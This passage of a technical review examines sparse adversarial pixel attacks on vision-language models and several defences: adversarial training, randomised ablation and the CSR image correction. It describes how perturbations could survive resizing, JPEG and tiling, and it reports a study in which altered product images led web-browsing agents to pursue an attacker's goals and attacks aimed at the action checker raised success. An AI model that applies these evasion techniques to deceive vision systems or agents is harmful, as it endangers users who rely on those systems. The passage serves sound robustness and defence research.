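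Smaller reductions use interpolation. Bilinear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. When it shrinks a 384-pixel image to the 336 pixels that LLaVA-1.5 uses, changing a single old pixel by 0.25 changes the most affected new pixel by between 0.06 and 0.22, depending on where the old pixel lies relative to the new grid. The average is about 0.13. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 old pixels and gives some of them negative weights, so it can also leave faint changes of the opposite sign nearby.

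Some of XSPA's effect survives resizing, because LLaVA-1.5's caption and answer scores fell even though the model takes neither of the image sizes given for the attack. But Hu and colleagues do not measure how much of the effect resizing removes, or test their images after JPEG compression, after filtering or against any defence. Botocan and colleagues, and Su and colleagues on ImageNet, changed the image after preprocessing, so their success rates apply to an attacker who controls the encoder's exact input.

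JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform to finely chequered. It rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed interval, which is generally wider for finer patterns. Changing one pixel's brightness by 64 out of 255 changes any weight by at most 16. In the JPEG standard's sample table for brightness, which many programs use at quality 50, 43 of the 64 intervals are wider than 32. In a flat part of the image, those 43 weights start at zero and round back to zero, which on average removes about two thirds of the change's energy and leaves a faint smear across the block. At quality 90 the intervals are about a fifth as wide, so much more of the change survives. JPEG also usually stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, which further weakens a change in hue.

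A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a flat area, one changed pixel among nine can never be the middle value, so a 3-by-3 filter removes it, however large the change. But a diagonal line two pixels wide fills five of the nine positions around each of its pixels. If those five change equally, the middle value is a changed one and the line survives. XSPA appears to use lines of this width, judging by its pixel count, and its smoothness penalty favours steady colours. A 5-by-5 filter would remove the line, which fills only nine of 25 positions, but it would also remove more of the photograph's real detail.

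Some models cut large images into tiles instead of shrinking them, and encode each tile separately. They often add a reduced copy of the whole image. If a model cuts a 768-pixel image into four 384-pixel tiles, an X across the whole image becomes a single diagonal line in each tile. A few changed pixels in one corner appear at full strength in one tile but are weaker in the reduced copy. Tiling can also help an attacker who knows the grid, because it preserves fine changes that shrinking would have blurred.

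These estimates assume that the attacker ignores the processing. An attacker who knows the processing steps can apply them, or a smooth approximation of them, before calculating each gradient, to look for changes that survive.

### Why training against dense changes leaves a gap

Adversarial training attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that it still gives the right output. Most of this work uses dense attacks, which can change every colour value, but only slightly. Such training does not necessarily protect against sparse attacks, which change only a few values but can change them by a large amount.

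To see the difference, suppose two linear models each compute a score from 1,000 colour values. Model A gives every value a weight of 0.01, while model B gives one value a weight of 1 and the others 0.001.

| Attack | Largest change in A's score | Largest change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by up to 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One value moves by up to 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Model B is five times as robust to the dense attack but a hundred times as vulnerable to the sparse one. Training only against dense changes would favour model B.

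Zhong and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing 20 of each image's 1,024 pixels to any colour. They combined two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients, and ran each attack for up to 10,000 iterations per image. An image counts towards a model's score only if all three attacks fail.

| Training | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
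| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Dense changes, L-infinity up to 8/255 | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| Changes with L2 up to 0.5 | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| Changes whose absolute values sum to at most 12 | 2 | 76.2% to 80.7% | 16.8% to 16.9% |
| Sparse changes from ordinary PGD | 2 | 77.5% to 90.0% | 2.4% to 4.5% |
| Sparse changes from Sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5% to 89.8% | 36.2% to 61.7% |

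Training against dense perturbations helped very little, while training against sparse ones helped much more, but only when the training attack was strong. One model trained with ordinary PGD classified 61.1 per cent of images correctly under PGD, but only 4.5 per cent under the full set of attacks.

Testing with gradient-based attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The weaker of the two models trained with Sparse-PGD kept over 75 per cent accuracy against Sparse-PGD, but only 36.2 per cent against random search. A defence that withstands XSPA, which relies entirely on gradients, could also fail against random search.

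Even the best figures in the table overstate robustness. Zhong and Liu also attacked the same models with solid blocks and found that training on scattered pixels protected poorly against them. Two 3-by-3 blocks contain only 18 pixels, which is within the 20-pixel budget, yet they reduced the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 46.7 per cent. The gap was larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. A model trained on sparse changes had an accuracy of 61.2 per cent against 200 scattered pixels, but 10.0 per cent against two 10-by-10 blocks, which also contain 200 pixels. The search over scattered pixels missed these more damaging arrangements, and the model's accuracy against the most damaging choice of 200 pixels cannot be above 10.0 per cent.

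Training against dense perturbations also covers sparse ones that stay within its magnitude bound. Zhong and Liu used such small changes, at most 8/255, to place a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels on each ImageNet-100 photograph, which reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy to 2.0 per cent. But XSPA's bound of 64/255 is well above those that robust encoders are usually trained for.

For CLIP, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, describe two ways to train a robust image encoder. TeCoA adjusts the encoder so that attacked images still match the text for their correct label. FARE needs no labels. If g₀ is the original encoder and g the new one, it minimises

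max ‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖², over all δ with no value larger than ε

so an attacked image keeps roughly the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. LLaVA can then use the new encoder without retraining. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE to the larger ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 encoders with ε at 2/255, a thirty-second of XSPA's bound, and evaluated the image encoders with dense attacks of the same size. Neither training objective includes the large changes that XSPA makes, and the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect protection against them. Running XSPA and saliency Top-k on a FARE encoder would test this directly.

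The extra robustness also comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, compared encoders on 16 datasets and found that FARE lowered average clean accuracy from 63.6 to 50.1 per cent. Under a dense attack of 1/255, FARE kept 48.9 per cent accuracy, while ordinary CLIP fell to 1.0 per cent.

### A guarantee from random subsets of pixels

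Because a failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed, some defences aim for a mathematical guarantee. Randomised ablation gives one for the number of changed pixels:

1. Choose k of the image's d pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Classify the image from those k pixels alone, using a model trained on such images.
3. Repeat with many random subsets and output the label with the most votes.

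If an attacker changes r pixels, a subset that contains none of them gives the same vote as before. The chance that a subset contains at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. No label's share of the votes can therefore change by more than Δ. If the winning label's share is above 1/2 + Δ, it keeps a majority whatever the attacker does with those r pixels. The guarantee holds for any colours and any positions, including solid blocks.

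The table applies this to a 32-by-32 image with 45 visible pixels.

| Changed pixels | Chance that a subset contains one | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.2% | Over 70.2% |
| 10 | 36.3% | Over 86.3% |
| 15 | 49.3% | Over 99.3% |
| 16 | 51.5% | No guarantee possible |

In practice the defence estimates the share of votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and each image needs many runs of the classifier.

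Showing fewer pixels extends the guarantee to more changed pixels but makes classification harder. For 16 changed pixels in a 224-by-224 image, the most that Botocan and colleagues allow, a guarantee is possible with up to about 2,100 visible pixels, or 4 per cent of the image. For XSPA, which changes 1,532 of 147,456 pixels, the limit is 66 visible pixels. An encoder is unlikely to recognise a photograph from 66 scattered pixels, so the guarantee is useful against a few changed pixels but not against changes to one per cent of an image. It also covers only a label, and extending it to a caption would require a way to vote on whole sentences.

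### Correcting the image before classification

Other defences leave the encoder alone and correct suspicious images as they arrive. Nie and colleagues base theirs, called CSR, on a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes across an image and removes fine detail. They found that blurring a clean photograph barely changes its CLIP vector, while blurring an adversarial one changes it sharply. CSR uses this difference in three steps:

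1. Blur the image and compare its vector with that of the original. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, classify the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise, adjust the image by up to 4/255 per colour value, moving its vector towards that of the blurred copy and away from that of the suspicious original.
3. Repeat the adjustment three times and classify the best version.

Nie and colleagues mainly tested dense attacks, but they also tried a solid 32-by-32-pixel block in the corner of the image and an attack that shifts colours across the whole image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16. TTC, a rival defence from 2025, pushes the image away from its suspicious vector without a blurred copy to guide it.

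| Defence | Clean | Dense attack, 4/255 | Corner block | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| TTC | 40.9% | 0.3% | 30.0% | 6.4% |
| CSR | 62.5% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 3.7% |

CSR kept 57.3 per cent accuracy against the block, and TTC kept 30.0 per cent. Part of that gap comes from TTC's lower accuracy on clean images. CSR kept 92 per cent of its clean accuracy and TTC 73 per cent. TTC did far better against the block than against the dense attack, so results on dense attacks do not reliably predict how well a defence handles other kinds.

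The block is a poor substitute for scattered pixels. On a 224-pixel image it covers 1,024 pixels, or 2 per cent of the area, but they fall in only four of the 196 patch tokens, all in one corner, where the block may miss the main object. The same number of pixels scattered at random would reach nearly every token. XSPA's lines also cross the middle of the image, where the object often is.

The filter should weaken isolated pixels. If Nie and colleagues define its radius of 40 in the usual way, the blur has a standard deviation of about 0.9 pixels and reduces an isolated change of 0.25 to about 0.05. A steady diagonal line two pixels wide would keep about 0.14, because neighbouring changes reinforce each other. An X in steady colours could therefore distort the blurred copy that CSR relies on, much as the colour shift does. CSR might still correct this distortion, but the block result does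 not show whether it would.

CSR's scores against dense attacks may also be too favourable. On Country211, a set of photographs labelled by country, accuracy was higher under attack (22.9 per cent) than on clean images (16.6 per cent). Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial images carry information about the boundary between labels. An untargeted attack pushes each image away from its correct label, so a defence that reverses the push may recover a label that CLIP would have missed on the clean image. An attacker who knew about the defence would try not to reveal this information. The block attack was targeted, and accuracy under it stayed below the clean score, so this problem is less likely to affect that result.

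CSR can also protect text generators. On 300 COCO photographs, a dense attack of 16/255 reduced LLaVA's captioning accuracy from 100 per cent on the clean images to 21.3 per cent, and CSR raised it to 64.3 per cent. For question answering, CSR raised accuracy from 22.6 to 65.6 per cent, so about a third of the outputs were still wrong on each task.

### From the models of 2023 to current systems

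Even the revised version of XSPA uses only BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023, and other models of about the same generation. Its results apply to a newer system only if that system's encoder has similar weaknesses and the perturbation still works after any processing before the encoder.

Dense attacks show that newer encoders can share such weaknesses. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, uses an encoder trained by its own developers instead of CLIP's. Nie and colleagues attacked it with M-Attack, which computes a perturbation on several surrogates together and may change every colour value in the image by up to 16/255. Captioning accuracy fell to 18.0 per cent, and CSR raised it to 57.0 per cent. This result may not carry over to XSPA, which changes only one per cent of the pixels and uses a single surrogate.

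Sparse changes can also transfer between different networks, at least on small images. Zhong and Liu computed 20-pixel perturbations for CIFAR-10 images on one convolutional network and tested them on another. The perturbations succeeded in 40 to 57 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 65 per cent on the network used to compute them. However, Gupta and colleagues' coloured dots almost never transferred between two CLIP encoders, so success depends heavily on the attack and the pair of models.

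In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied agents that browse websites using closed models such as GPT-4o, whose weights are private. The attacker was a seller who could alter only the picture of their own product, which covered less than 5 per cent of the page's pixels, and could change each colour value by at most 16/256. Across 200 tasks, the attacks made agents pursue the attacker's goal, such as adding the product to the cart, in up to 67 per cent of cases.

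Despite the figure of 5 per cent, this is a dense attack on one region, because every pixel inside the picture could change. Some agents had another weak point besides the closed model, a separate captioner that turned pictures into text. An attacker who has the captioner's weights can compute gradients for it, so a system built on a new model can inherit a weakness from an older part. Adding a component to check the agent's actions reduced attack success by 23 per cent in relative terms when the attacker ignored the checker, but raised attack success when the attacker targeted the checker as well.

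GPT-4o is now two years old, and an attacker on a current closed model also has to compute the perturbation on surrogates and make it survive resizing, compression and tiling that they may know little about. Even on an open model, XSPA did not get its chosen category into any of 214 captions. A one-per-cent perturbation from a single surrogate is therefore unlikely to control what a current closed model writes, though it might still make its answers less accurate. Testing this requires little more than submitting XSPA and Top-k images through the model's ordinary interface, along with the clean photographs and versions with random colours in the same positions.

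In robots and cars, a camera sits between the attacker and the encoder. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels on LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical forms of sparse perturbation. A sticker appears as a solid shape that changes size and position in the image as the vehicle moves, so results for blocks of pixels are more relevant to it than results for scattered pixels. To change individual pixels, an attacker would generally need access to the video after the camera has recorded it.
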